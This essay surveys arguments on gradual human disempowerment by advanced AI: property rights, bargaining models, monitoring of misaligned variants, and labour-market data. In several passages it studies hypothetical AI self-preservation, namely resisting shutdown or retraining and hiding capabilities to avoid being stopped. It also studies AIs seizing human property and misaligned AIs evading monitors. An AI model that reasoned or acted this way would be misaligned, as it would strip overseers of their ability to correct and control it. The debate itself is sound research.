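Davidson also thinks the paper is too pessimistic about human income. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies would push their pay down towards the cost of the compute they run on, and governments could tax the rest at more than 50%. He suggests a form of universal basic capital, funded by AI taxes, in which people may spend only the returns and can leave the investing to AI advisers. Everyone could also have an AI system that represented their political interests, which he thinks would help with many of the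 problems of overseeing an automated state.

He also doesn't agree that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. People can be selfish, narrow-minded and incompetent, and he thinks refusing to hand over control to aligned and more capable AI could be "a grave mistake". Letting humans keep the big decisions might one day look like leaving those decisions to a ten-year-old. One reader of *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* agrees that humanity will probably lose its power, but doesn't think this would necessarily be bad if it happened peacefully.

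Finally, Davidson asks why people couldn't deal with these problems as they appear. A coup or an AI takeover may leave no time to respond once the danger is obvious, so he wants people to work on those now. Gradual disempowerment would by definition be slower. People would understand it better once it had started, they would have powerful AI to help, and they would have more reason to stop it as it got worse.

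Davidson then tried to make the best case he could for the other side. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering truthful AI because it sells badly, and people come to believe that it is fine for AI systems to spend more and more of the world's resources on their own aims. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, and the strongest version required AI that was somewhat misaligned, though not power-seeking.

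### Kulveit's replies

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as aligned. Kulveit replied to Davidson that the danger remains even if AI does what its developer wants and approves of. In his view, it would disappear only if AI were aligned in a far stronger sense, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson answered that if AI were aligned even in the weaker sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

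Kulveit's main point about loyal AI advisers is that they may not be loyal to the person they advise. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, he argues that the smartest systems will probably come from powerful companies and governments, and that how they are built will determine whose goals they serve. Few people will have a system at home that represents them personally. Duvenaud expects governments to keep the most capable models for themselves and to deny citizens any that could organise an effective protest. The fitter's adviser might find her the cheapest flat in town but refuse to help her bring down the minister who froze her payment.

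Kulveit sees two possibilities for people in high office. A ministry's AI might serve the ministry as an institution, and the minister would gradually be reduced to signing what it recommends. Or it might serve the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice what was happening and change the system's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, which include protecting its people. Kulveit's reply does not settle either question.

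He does offer a precedent for formal power that no longer means much. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name. Centuries ago, the king had a large say in those taxes and could spend the money, but now he has almost no say. Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. I think the example shows only that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it.

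 The royal family also kept its palaces, so people can lose nearly all their power without becoming poor.

Kulveit thinks property and taxes both depend on the state, because owners need it to enforce their claims and everyone else needs it to collect taxes and pay them out. Davidson asked why this would be more dangerous than today, when property already depends on the state. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf said that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This is the best reply in the exchange because it doesn't assume that governments will become less reliable. Even if they broke their promises only as often as they do now, the damage would be much greater once people had no wages to fall back on.

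Kulveit also complains of a "shell game" in the replies he gets. When he says that people will lose their economic power, economists tell him the state will redistribute. When he says the state may stop responding to people, others tell him that culture and democratic institutions will prevent it. When he raises doubts about culture, they suggest an economic or political solution. Each answer is reasonable, but each relies on a part of society that has the same problem. This is a good objection to anyone who assumes that the other parts will keep working. It doesn't show that they will all fail, because a working democracy might repair a failing economy instead of being corrupted by it.

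Kulveit argues against waiting until problems appear, because he expects that by the time AI is good enough to solve them, weaker AI will already have changed the institutions that would have to act. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, concludes that governments should pass such taxes before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Leaders might also see the danger and accept it. One of Kulveit's coauthors suggested that some would happily be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI take over, and that their rivals would feel pressure to do the same.

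### How hard competition would push

Davidson's most useful criticism is that the paper rarely says how strong the pressures are. A country that spends money on feeding people would fall behind a rival that invests the same amount, and it helps to estimate how far.

Suppose two countries each produce 100 units a year, and every 100 units they reinvest adds 20 to the next year's output. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 5 units a year keeping its people alive and reinvests the rest.

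| | Output after 30 years | Lead of the country that spends nothing on people |
|---|---|---|
| Spends nothing on people | 23,700 | |
| Spends 5 every year | 22,600 | 5% |
| Spends 5% of output every year | 18,500 | 29% |

If the cost of necessities stays at 5, the ruthless country gets about 5% ahead and then stays there, because the payments soon become a tiny part of a huge economy. Few governments would have to let their people starve to avoid falling 5% behind. If the cost of necessities grows as fast as the economy, the payments always take 5% of output, and the country that makes them would fall further behind its competitor every year.

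Duvenaud expects much the same sequence, in which people live well, perhaps for a long time, while the machine economy grows around them, and the danger comes when land or energy runs short. Others might then regard it as "criminally decadent" for a few families to use an acre that could run millions of digital minds. He sees a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. Yet he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever, and says only that they would be in a very vulnerable position.

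## The view that trade and law can protect people from more capable AI

A retired bookkeeper may be weaker than all her neighbours, and nobody needs her work, but they don't take her house. Some economists and legal scholars think people could live on similar terms with far more capable AI systems, because both sides would gain from trade and from laws that protect everyone's property. Their argument is about AI systems that have their own goals, rather than ones that only carry out their owners' wishes. If it is right, people could be safe even if no AI system cares about them.

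### A country to retire in

Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, asks what you would look for in a new country if you had to leave your own. You would want friends there, cheap goods, protection from theft and violence, and a use for your skills, though that last would matter less if you were retiring. You probably wouldn't choose a country because its people were short, stupid and sickly, or because they gave the right answers in a survey of values.

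Hanson thinks people should judge future robots in the same way. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, humanity will be like a retiree with little to sell, and will depend on the robots respecting property. If they settle disputes with people under the law they use among themselves, he expects our "retirement income" to buy a comfortable place in a very rich world. He thinks economic reasons, as well as empathy, stop us from killing retirees and taking their things, and in a later post, *Retiring Humans*, he complains that many people credit only empathy.

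The comparison depends on the retiree having savings. The fitter has none, so a law that protects property helps her only if somebody has already given her shares or a pension. The comparison also depends on prices staying low, and robots that never steal could still outbid her for land and energy.

AI systems might also change the law. Hanson notes that immigrants to a democracy could vote to overturn the rules under which the natives prosper. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib describe a similar danger. Copying an AI system is cheap, so whoever bought the most compute could get the most votes. They suggest denying votes to AI systems that merely serve somebody, and preventing ordinary majorities from removing some rights, as the US Bill of Rights does.

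### Why AIs might leave human property alone

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives one of the economic reasons. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He points out that the property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion, and that the other 49 states could amend the constitution, take all of it and easily win the war. He thinks they don't mainly because every other owner would then wonder who was next. When the Bolsheviks seized most of Russia's land and factories after 1917, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. (A civil war was going on at the time, so the seizures can't explain the whole collapse.)

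Assadi would therefore let AIs own property and earn wages, so that they too would lose if property became insecure. Suppose people own 5% of everything, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI becomes about 5% richer, but if the seizure creates more than a 5% risk that it will later lose everything, it loses on average. If people own only 0.5%, a risk of just over 0.5% is enough to deter the seizure. So people become safer in one respect as their share of the world shrinks, provided that robbing them still makes other owners fear for their own property.

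Interviewing Assadi for AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan objected that AIs could agree to rob only those who produce nothing. An AI that still did useful work would then have little to fear, and everyone would know who could be robbed. Assadi replied that if newer models keep replacing older ones, every AI can expect to become obsolete and live on its savings, as people do, so it would not want a rule that the useless lose their property. He recognised that AIs might avoid obsolescence through constant upgrades, but asked why people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan answered that an AI's workings are much easier to inspect and change than a brain's.

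Assadi names three cases in which his argument fails. A single superintelligence would have no other owners to worry about. AIs that were superhuman at coordinating might rob people without robbing each other. And AIs might settle on a rule that only AIs can own things. He considers the first unlikely, because he puts the chance of AI rapidly improving its own software, without more chips, at 5–10%. He answers the second by arguing that even rational parties hide information and break promises. Amazon, for example, is far better organised than a beach ice cream seller but doesn't take his stall.

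The third worries me less than it might if AIs formed a separate society, but

 the line between people and machines is still an easy one to agree on, as a reader of *Retiring Humans* objected. Assadi's own worst precedent is Tasmania, where British settlers met people who had been cut off for thousands of years, slaughtered many of them and removed the rest to a penal colony. He guesses that AIs are more likely to rob people if a powerful and clearly separate AI society appears suddenly than if many kinds of AI slowly join firms that people already run.

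### Trade as a reason for peace

Assadi's AIs need nothing from people, whereas a related proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) relies on trade. Under today's law, an AI system is its company's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has reason to switch the first one off or retrain it. The AI has reason to resist, since it can't pursue its goals afterwards. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off at peace. The following payoffs are invented, with people's first and the AI's second.

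| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by attacking too and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and each get 1.

Threatening the AI with punishment achieves little, because it already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be switched off is hard to make credible, since people could withdraw it later, and people lose whatever the AI gains from it. A peace treaty alone would not work either, because a serious breach would leave nobody to enforce it in court.

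Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People might give an AI computing time in return for a cure for a cancer. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and makes both sides better off. If years of such deals add 4 to each side's payoff from peace, bringing it to 7, while the payoff from attacking a peaceful partner stays at 5, neither side wants to attack first. Each would still attack if it expected the other to.

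Matthew Barnett supports similar rights in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). An AI that wants only to make paperclips, and is about as capable as a person, would get more paperclips by working and buying them than by stealing them and risking deactivation.

The proposal works only while people have something to sell. If the AI's gain from trade falls from 4 to 0, peace is again worth 3 to it, while attacking is worth 5. Salib and Goldstein admit this limit and set aside the most powerful systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans", though they expect comparative advantage to keep people useful for longer than many assume. In *Liberalism Forever* they also accept that the effect of comparative advantage on wages reverses if AI is short of the same things people need to live. Noah Smith made the same exception for energy.

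Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even a selfish superintelligence that nobody can punish might spare people. Suppose it can take either 100 tonnes of zinc from them this year and 10 in every later year, because they then see little point in mining, or 40 tonnes every year. It does better taking 40 if it values a tonne next year at more than two-thirds of a tonne this year. It also has to limit what it takes if people can move to a rival AI. If it has only one chance to take anything, people can refuse to mine unless it pays them in advance.

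In Thompson's model, the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish, can't escape and can't get to care about the future. But in all these cases the AI wants something people make. Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to limit the harm it does, which would be difficult if they owned nothing it wanted. Even where his argument holds, people may survive on bad terms. He notes that, by the same logic, an AI that enslaved people would keep them healthy enough to work.

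### Peace on worse terms than before

Suppose a village lives on 100 sacks of grain a year. A stronger neighbour arrives, and a fight would leave the village with 40. The neighbour offers 50. The village accepts and avoids a fight, but the villagers now have half of what they had before.

The 40 sacks are the village's disagreement point, which is what a party is left with if bargaining fails. Bargaining guarantees the village at least those 40 sacks, but not the 100 it used to have. One reader of Barnett's post argued that, by the same logic, as people's position weakens, AIs might eventually "offer" them a painless death if they don't resist, and both sides would still prefer that to a war. Barnett replied that even extortion would not leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth. He acknowledged that he hadn't fully defended this claim.

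*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) tests that claim with a mathematical model in which people and an AI divide one unit of resources. The table defines the symbols and gives example values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x | People's share of the resources | They bargain over it |
| s | Productivity of resources in human hands (1 before AI) | 10 |
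| b_H | People's welfare before AI | 0.63 |
| x_h | The share that restores that welfare | 0.1 |
| κ | The AI's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources | 100 |
| θ | The AI's independence, the fraction of its output it would keep without people | 0 to 1 |
| x̄ | The smallest share that keeps people able to work for the AI | 0.05 |
| α | The AI's alignment, the weight it gives to human welfare instead of its own goal | 0 to 1 |
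| δ | The fraction of their old welfare that people lose if bargaining fails | 0.5 |
| d_H | People's disagreement point, (1 − δ) × b_H | 0.32 |
| γ | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its highest possible output | 0 at first |
| p | The AI's bargaining power, such as patience or speed | 0 to 1 |

Human welfare is

u_H = 1 − e^(−s × x)

Before AI, people had all the resources (x = 1) at a productivity of 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or 0.63. When AI makes the resources people hold ten times as productive, they need only a tenth of all resources for the same welfare.

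The AI's output, G, is κ × (1 − x) if people get at least x̄. If they get less, they can't do their part, and its output is only θ × κ × (1 − x). Its payoff is

u_A = (1 − α) × G + α × u_H

The two sides settle on the share that maximises

(u_H − d_H)^(1−p) × (u_A − d_A)^p

where d_A is the AI's disagreement point. That is its payoff with all the resources and no help from people, minus γ × κ. Each bracket is one side's gain from agreeing, and a higher p gives more weight to the AI's.

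Suppose an AI doesn't care about people (α = 0) and can't produce anything without them (θ = 0). With equal bargaining power, people get about a quarter of the resources, and their welfare is 0.92, compared with 0.63 before AI. But as the AI's bargaining power approaches 1, it offers only the 0.05 that keeps them working, and their welfare falls to 0.39. They accept because a breakdown would leave them with 0.32. So people can lose from a peaceful bargain even when the AI depends on them completely.

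*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives egg farming as a real example. Farmers who cared mainly about egg production kept chickens in miserable conditions because that was the cheapest way to get eggs. Pressure for better treatment came from people who cared about the chickens themselves.

Mohseni compares people's welfare with life before AI, not with subsistence, so the model doesn't show whether a fall from 0.63 to 0.39 means smaller houses or hunger.

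### Two kinds of leverage

In Mohseni's model, people have leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them if it needs what they supply or if they can damage it.

Suppose the AI would produce 80 without people (θ = 0.8). If it gives them slightly more than the tenth they need, it produces almost 90, so both sides gain. If it would produce 95 without them, the same deal would lower its output by about 5, so it refuses. Trade alone can therefore keep people as well off as before only if the AI would keep less than 90% of its output without them. Raising κ from 100 to 1,000 multiplies all these outputs by ten but leaves the limit at 90%.

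People still have a comparative advantage when θ is 0.95. Their work adds at most 5 to the AI's output, but the AI would have to give up 10 to restore their old welfare. The fitter had the same problem when her work was worth $10 a day and her groceries cost more than that. Competition between AIs for human workers can raise people's share to at most 1 − θ, which is 5% here.

The ability to do damage can make up the difference. An AI that doesn't care about people can accept a deal that restores their old welfare only if

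x_h < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose the AI needs nobody (θ = 1), but people could destroy data centres worth 15 of its 100 units of output. Then γ is 0.15, and the AI would rather give up a tenth of the resources than fight. If it becomes capable enough to produce 1,000 units and people can still destroy only 15, γ falls to 0.015 and the AI would rather fight. Even while the threat works, the AI would be better off if people didn't exist, so Mohseni doesn't count the relationship as mutually beneficial.

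### How much the AI would have to care

Once the AI needs nobody and people can't damage it, only its concern for them can restore their old welfare. With κ at 100, giving people a tenth of the resources costs the AI 10 units of output and gives people 0.63 units of welfare. The AI gains from this only if

α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × 10

which requires α to be at least 0.94. If human productivity rises a hundredfold instead, people need only a hundredth of the resources. That costs the AI 1 unit, and the bound falls to 0.61.

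| Capability (κ) | Human productivity (s) | Cost to the AI | Minimum α under any bargain | α needed if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

These values of α depend on the units in which the model measures output and welfare, so 0.94 doesn't mean that an AI has to be 94% good. It's more useful to know that the required alignment approaches 1 if AI capability grows faster than human productivity, and stays the same if both grow at the same rate.

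### Promises, rival AIs and cheaper suppliers

People could try to settle the terms before the AI becomes too strong. Suppose they now get 60 units, and a more capable AI could produce enough to give them 80 and still be better off. Once it is stronger, it could give them only 30. If people foresee this, they will stop its development while they still can, and neither side gains. A binding promise of 80 would solve the problem, but the AI may later outwit whoever enforces it. Mohseni therefore recommends building such commitments while people still have leverage.

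In one of Mohseni's numerical examples, people stop a mutually beneficial transition in 65% of the situations tested when alignment (α) is 0, and in 86% when it is 0.8. Moderate alignment makes them stop it more often because the early AI treats them so well that they have more to lose. They no longer stop it only when α exceeds about 0.995.

If people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI also has a reason to hide its abilities. An aligned AI that wants to keep operating has this reason too, so catching an AI hiding its abilities doesn't show that it is misaligned. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to stop an AI on capability alone.

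Even an AI that treats people well may lose ground to others that don't. Suppose an aligned variant leaves people a share x_a of its resources, while a misaligned variant keeps everything. Monitors catch the misaligned variant with probability q and take a fraction σ of its resources. If variants grow in proportion to what they keep, the misaligned one spreads when

σ × q < x_a

With x_a at 0.1, σ at 0.5 and q at 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.15, which is larger than x_a, so the misaligned variant dies out. If q falls to 0.1, the expected penalty falls to 0.05. The misaligned variant keeps 95 of every 100 units while the aligned one keeps 90, so the misaligned one takes over. If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads. In that case, if q starts at 0.3, misaligned variants die out when they hold less than a third of the resources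 and take over when they hold more.

One very kind AI wouldn't solve this. Every AI that cares even a little about people benefits when another AI pays to support them, so the others can leave most of the spending to the kindest one. That AI then has less to invest in its own growth and grows the slowest.

People also have leverage only if the AI can't replace them with a cheaper supplier. Suppose an AI needs technicians for a data centre, and either of two towns can provide them. Each town had an income of 100 before AI and would have 40 without the contract. The AI would pay up to 500, but the towns undercut each other until the price falls to 40. Both end up poorer than they were before AI, even though the AI depends heavily on technicians.

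A group that controls something no one else can supply does much better. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control the chips and their supply chain. They stay as well off as before, even with no alignment, until θ exceeds 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when θ is 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, which seems likely but isn't a result of the model. Control of chips could therefore protect the fitter only if the people who have it choose to use it for her.

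### Are people cheap to keep?

Barnett argues that as people become less important, harming them becomes easier but also less worthwhile. Hunter-gatherers, for example, rarely get in the way of others' plans, so few people have a reason to attack them. He acknowledges that people destroy wild animals' homes without meaning harm, but points out that humans, unlike animals, can negotiate. AIs might also protect weaker minds because they could later be the weaker ones themselves.

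Mohseni agrees that growth shrinks the share of resources needed to satisfy people, but replies that this doesn't give an AI a reason to leave them that share. An AI that doesn't care about people, doesn't need them and has nothing to fear from them gains by taking even their last thousandth of the resources. This is correct, but it depends on the AI having nothing to fear. The smaller the share people need, the less leverage they need to keep it. If they need only a thousandth, they can keep it as long as taking it would reduce the AI's output by more than a thousandth.

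Much then depends on whether the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that it can always put more resources to valuable use and that their value to it outgrows their value to people. Mohseni argues that almost any open-ended goal is insatiable in this sense, while people's need for land, food and energy can shrink only so far. But an AI whose goal was to run one factory well might have no use for the fitter's street. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. Where the AI was independent and powerful and people had much to lose, the median alignment required was 0.984 if the value of its goal grew with capability, and 0.511 if it didn't.

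People may also want the power to correct the AI, which isn't cheap for the AI to grant. In an extension of the model, c is the weight people place on that power, ρ is the chance that they use it to change the AI's goal, and g is how fully the AI is achieving that goal, from 0 to 1. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, α must be at least

ρ × g / (ρ × g + c)

With c at 0.2 and g at 1, the bound rises from 0.6 to 0.8 as ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.8. With better oversight, the AI has more to lose by accepting correction, so it has to care more. This is Mohseni's reply to Barnett, and it covers even AI with limited goals. The reply doesn't show that such an AI would let the fitter starve, since she could have plenty to eat in a world that people could no longer correct.

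Mohseni also accepts that people lose nothing if the AI leaves them alone. In that case, δ is 0 and their disagreement point is their old life. But δ is above 0 if the AI outbids people for the land and energy they live on, even if it never attacks anyone.

### Could leverage last?

Mohseni assumes that AI will come to need people less and that the damage people can do will shrink relative to AI's output. Neither is a result of the model. New tasks for people might keep appearing, and AI can't become independent until robots can build and maintain the whole supply chain for its chips. Biology gives reason to worry about what happens after that. Cells have kept their mitochondria, which supply them with energy, for well over a billion years, but the microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done.

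Most of Mohseni's results also assume that AI bargains as a single party, as Salib and Goldstein do. Assadi's argument needs many AIs that own property and worry about each other. In Mohseni's terms, the insecurity AIs would feel after people were robbed would add to γ, and it might not fade as AI gets richer. People with explosives can destroy a fixed number of data centres, but a rich AI economy would lose more than a poor one if a collapse of trust halved output. If AIs saw the robbery of people as a threat to themselves, γ could stay large long after human labour had lost its value.

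Mohseni argues that any legal solution needs somebody to enforce the law. Once people can't, the enforcer is either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. An AI court might still protect human owners out of self-interest, as Assadi expects. But it could protect every AI's property just as well under a law that excluded people, unless the AIs believed that such a law would one day exclude them too.

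## Are wages falling, and are necessities getting dearer?

The kitchen fitter would need courts and public payments much less if she could keep living on her wage. Whether she can depends on what she earns and on what food, rent and heating cost. Firms in the United States are hiring more slowly for office work, especially beginners, but by December 2026 there was no sign of the general collapse in pay that Barnett thinks possible.

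### The missing office jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The report compares the current number of US white-collar jobs with the number there would be if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. There are about 31.9 million jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than the roughly 33.4 million expected from the earlier trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

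Most of the shortfall in these jobs comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. If a firm has 100 bookkeepers, and each year ten retire and it hires six, it will have 88 after three years without laying anyone off. The researchers think something like this has happened across the country.

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. More than half of the gap between white-collar employment and its pre-pandemic trend consists of jobs that were never added, so the size of the gap depends on whether office work would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. If employment was on trend at the end of 2019, growth about 0.7 percentage points a year slower would be enough to produce the whole gap. The researchers caution that AI may not explain all of it. Interest rates are higher, and many firms are still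 reversing their pandemic hiring spree.

Job advertisements give a better reason to suspect AI. In the year to June 2026, the share of advertisements that were for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This comparison helps to rule out causes that affect every industry equally, but industries that took up AI early may also have hired unusually heavily in 2021 or suffered more from higher interest rates. The change is also small. If 20 in every 100 advertisements were normally for entry-level jobs, about 18 or 19 would have been that year.

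Other reports also suggest that beginners are the worst affected. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) describes new data in which some recent graduates, particularly in computer science, face a job market as tough as in a major recession. Anthropic (2026) cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues as evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

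### Why unemployment has hardly moved

A study by Anthropic finds no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI since late 2022, but some signs that firms have hired fewer young people in exposed occupations. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist, updated the analysis in 2026 and found, according to Fortune (2026), that unemployment had not worsened for people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates, compared with people in less exposed jobs. US unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many vacancies as unemployed people.

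Anthropic sells the AI whose effects it is measuring, so it has an interest in the answer. But McCrory's unemployment data come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. His result is also consistent with the missing jobs. A graduate who wanted to be a bookkeeper but works in a café isn't counted as an unemployed bookkeeper. Neither is a graduate still looking for her first job, because statisticians classify unemployed people by their previous occupation. Unemployment among bookkeepers can therefore stay low even if very few people enter the occupation.

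The fitter may even be better off for now. *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026) discusses another Burning Glass analysis, which suggests that Americans without a degree may have their best job market in years. The gap between their unemployment rate and graduates' has shrunk, though possibly in part because graduates are doing worse.

There is less agreement about pay. Korinek and colleagues call the evidence on starting wages in occupations exposed to AI mixed, and describe AI's effects on the labour market as a whole as "relatively muted". This is evidence against a collapse having already begun, but much weaker evidence about what will happen when AI can do more.

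### What AI still fails to do at work

In the pessimistic economic models, wages collapse when machines can do nearly all work, and AI is still well short of that. In Hong's November 2026 tests, no AI model met Epoch AI's staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check the result may not help much. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. An employer might accept 82% of the standard at a tiny fraction of the price, but only if the missing 18% doesn't make the rest unusable. A report with a serious mistake is worth little until someone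 finds the mistake, and for now a person usually has to do that.

Hong and colleagues say ordinary benchmarks make AI look more capable than this because many contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and because companies sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. Their colleague Anson Ho had earlier tried to hand his own job to AI. It failed every task, but he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

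Freelance work gives a better idea of the pace. The *Remote Labor Index* tests AI on 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's page on it. That averages about 25 hours and a little under $600 per project. The Center for AI Safety reported in July 2026 that the best model, Fable 5, did acceptable work on 15.8% of the projects. By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, more than doubling the score in about four months.

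Even a score of 100% would not mean full automation. The projects are self-contained and a freelancer can do all of them at a computer, but much paid work involves colleagues, customers or physical objects.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and four colleagues, including McCrory, wrote the most detailed recent scenarios of what comes next, covering the period to 2030, for the Anthropic Institute in September 2026. The institute belongs to Anthropic, which would earn a great deal in the more dramatic scenarios. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and McCrory stresses in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that none of them is predetermined.

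The model has two groups of workers. About 62% of US workers are in cognitive occupations, which include management, sales, office work and professions such as teaching. The other group is everyone else, including the fitter, and AI cannot do their work. Each scenario sets the share of the economy's tasks that AI can help with or take over (m), and how often people use it for those tasks (d). Multiplying the two gives the share of all work done with AI. In mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues put m at 0.14 and d at 0.10, so AI was involved in about 1.4% of work. In the extreme scenario, m reaches 0.5 and d reaches 0.6 by 2030, so AI is involved in 30% of work.

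A scenario also specifies how much of this work AI does without a person, and how many new tasks for people appear as others are automated. Between 1947 and 1987, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones. From 1987 to 2017, about one new task appeared for every two that were automated. In the extreme scenario, no new tasks for people appear.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
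|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work AI does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
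| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The labour share starts at 60% in each scenario, a conventional value for the US rather than the latest official figure. In the substantial scenario, it falls by four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

In the extreme scenario, the economy is 32% larger than it would have been without AI, but workers receive 45% of it instead of 60%, so their total income is about the same. Income from capital is 81% higher.

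#### What decides the average wage

The average wage depends on whether machines become scarce. To a first approximation,

change in average wage = m × d × a − ⅔ × change in the rental price of capital

where a is the saving on each piece of work done with AI, and ⅔ is capital's 40% share of income divided by labour's 60%. In the substantial scenario, the first part is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 5.4%. But firms that want more machines bid up the cost of renting them by 4.6%, which takes back about three percentage points and leaves workers with a gain of roughly 2%.

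Korinek and colleagues assume that the stock of capital grows by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price. In their extreme scenario, the average wage then ends up 9.7% higher than without AI. If capital grew by only 1% for every 1% rise, the average wage would be 9.2% lower, and if investors supplied as much capital as was demanded without a rise in its rental price, it would be 30% higher. Whether AI raises or lowers the average wage therefore depends on how fast people can build machines and data centres. For the same reason, Barnett worries about a period when factories and railways lag behind the supply of AI workers.

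Employers' reluctance to cut pay matters just as much to people in cognitive jobs. In the main version of the extreme scenario, their pay moves halfway each year toward the level at which everyone would find work. If pay adjusted immediately, it would be 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If it adjusted very slowly, pay would be 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24% would be unemployed. Steady pay and weak hiring, which is roughly what the US has now, could therefore be an early form of the loss that would otherwise appear as lower pay.

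#### How far this is from subsistence

Suppose an office worker would have earned $100 a day without AI, and needs $30 for food and rent. In the extreme scenario she earns $88.50, or about $58 if pay adjusts immediately. It would take about ten successive falls of 11.5% to bring her wage down to $30. Losing her job is a much bigger threat, since nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in this scenario. Korinek and colleagues calculate that payments of about 9% of GDP would restore the income of cognitive workers as a group and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off.

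The fitter earns a third more than she would have without AI, but only because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Korinek and colleagues give this omission as their main reason for stopping at 2030. The scenario is extreme compared with most economic forecasts, but people still do most of the work in it, so it doesn't show what would happen under full automation.

Today's calm labour market doesn't rule it out either, because all three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 readings and hardly differ until after 2027. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults, whose typical answers imply something close to the substantial scenario. But respondents disagreed a great deal, and about 30% expected AI to save no time at all, even on tasks that suit it.

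### The price of necessities

A wage of $88.50 is enough only while food and rent stay cheap. In the Anthropic Institute's model, the economy makes a single product and everyone's pay is an amount of that product, so food can't become more expensive while software becomes cheaper. The model also has no land. The employment studies don't measure prices either, so they don't show whether necessities are getting more expensive.

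AI should lower the price of anything that consists mostly of mental work, but it may raise the price of things that data centres and robot factories also need. Both effects apply to many goods.

| | Why AI could make it cheaper | Why AI could make it dearer | How supply could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | AI does the lawyer's work | Very little reason | Almost at once, with more compute |
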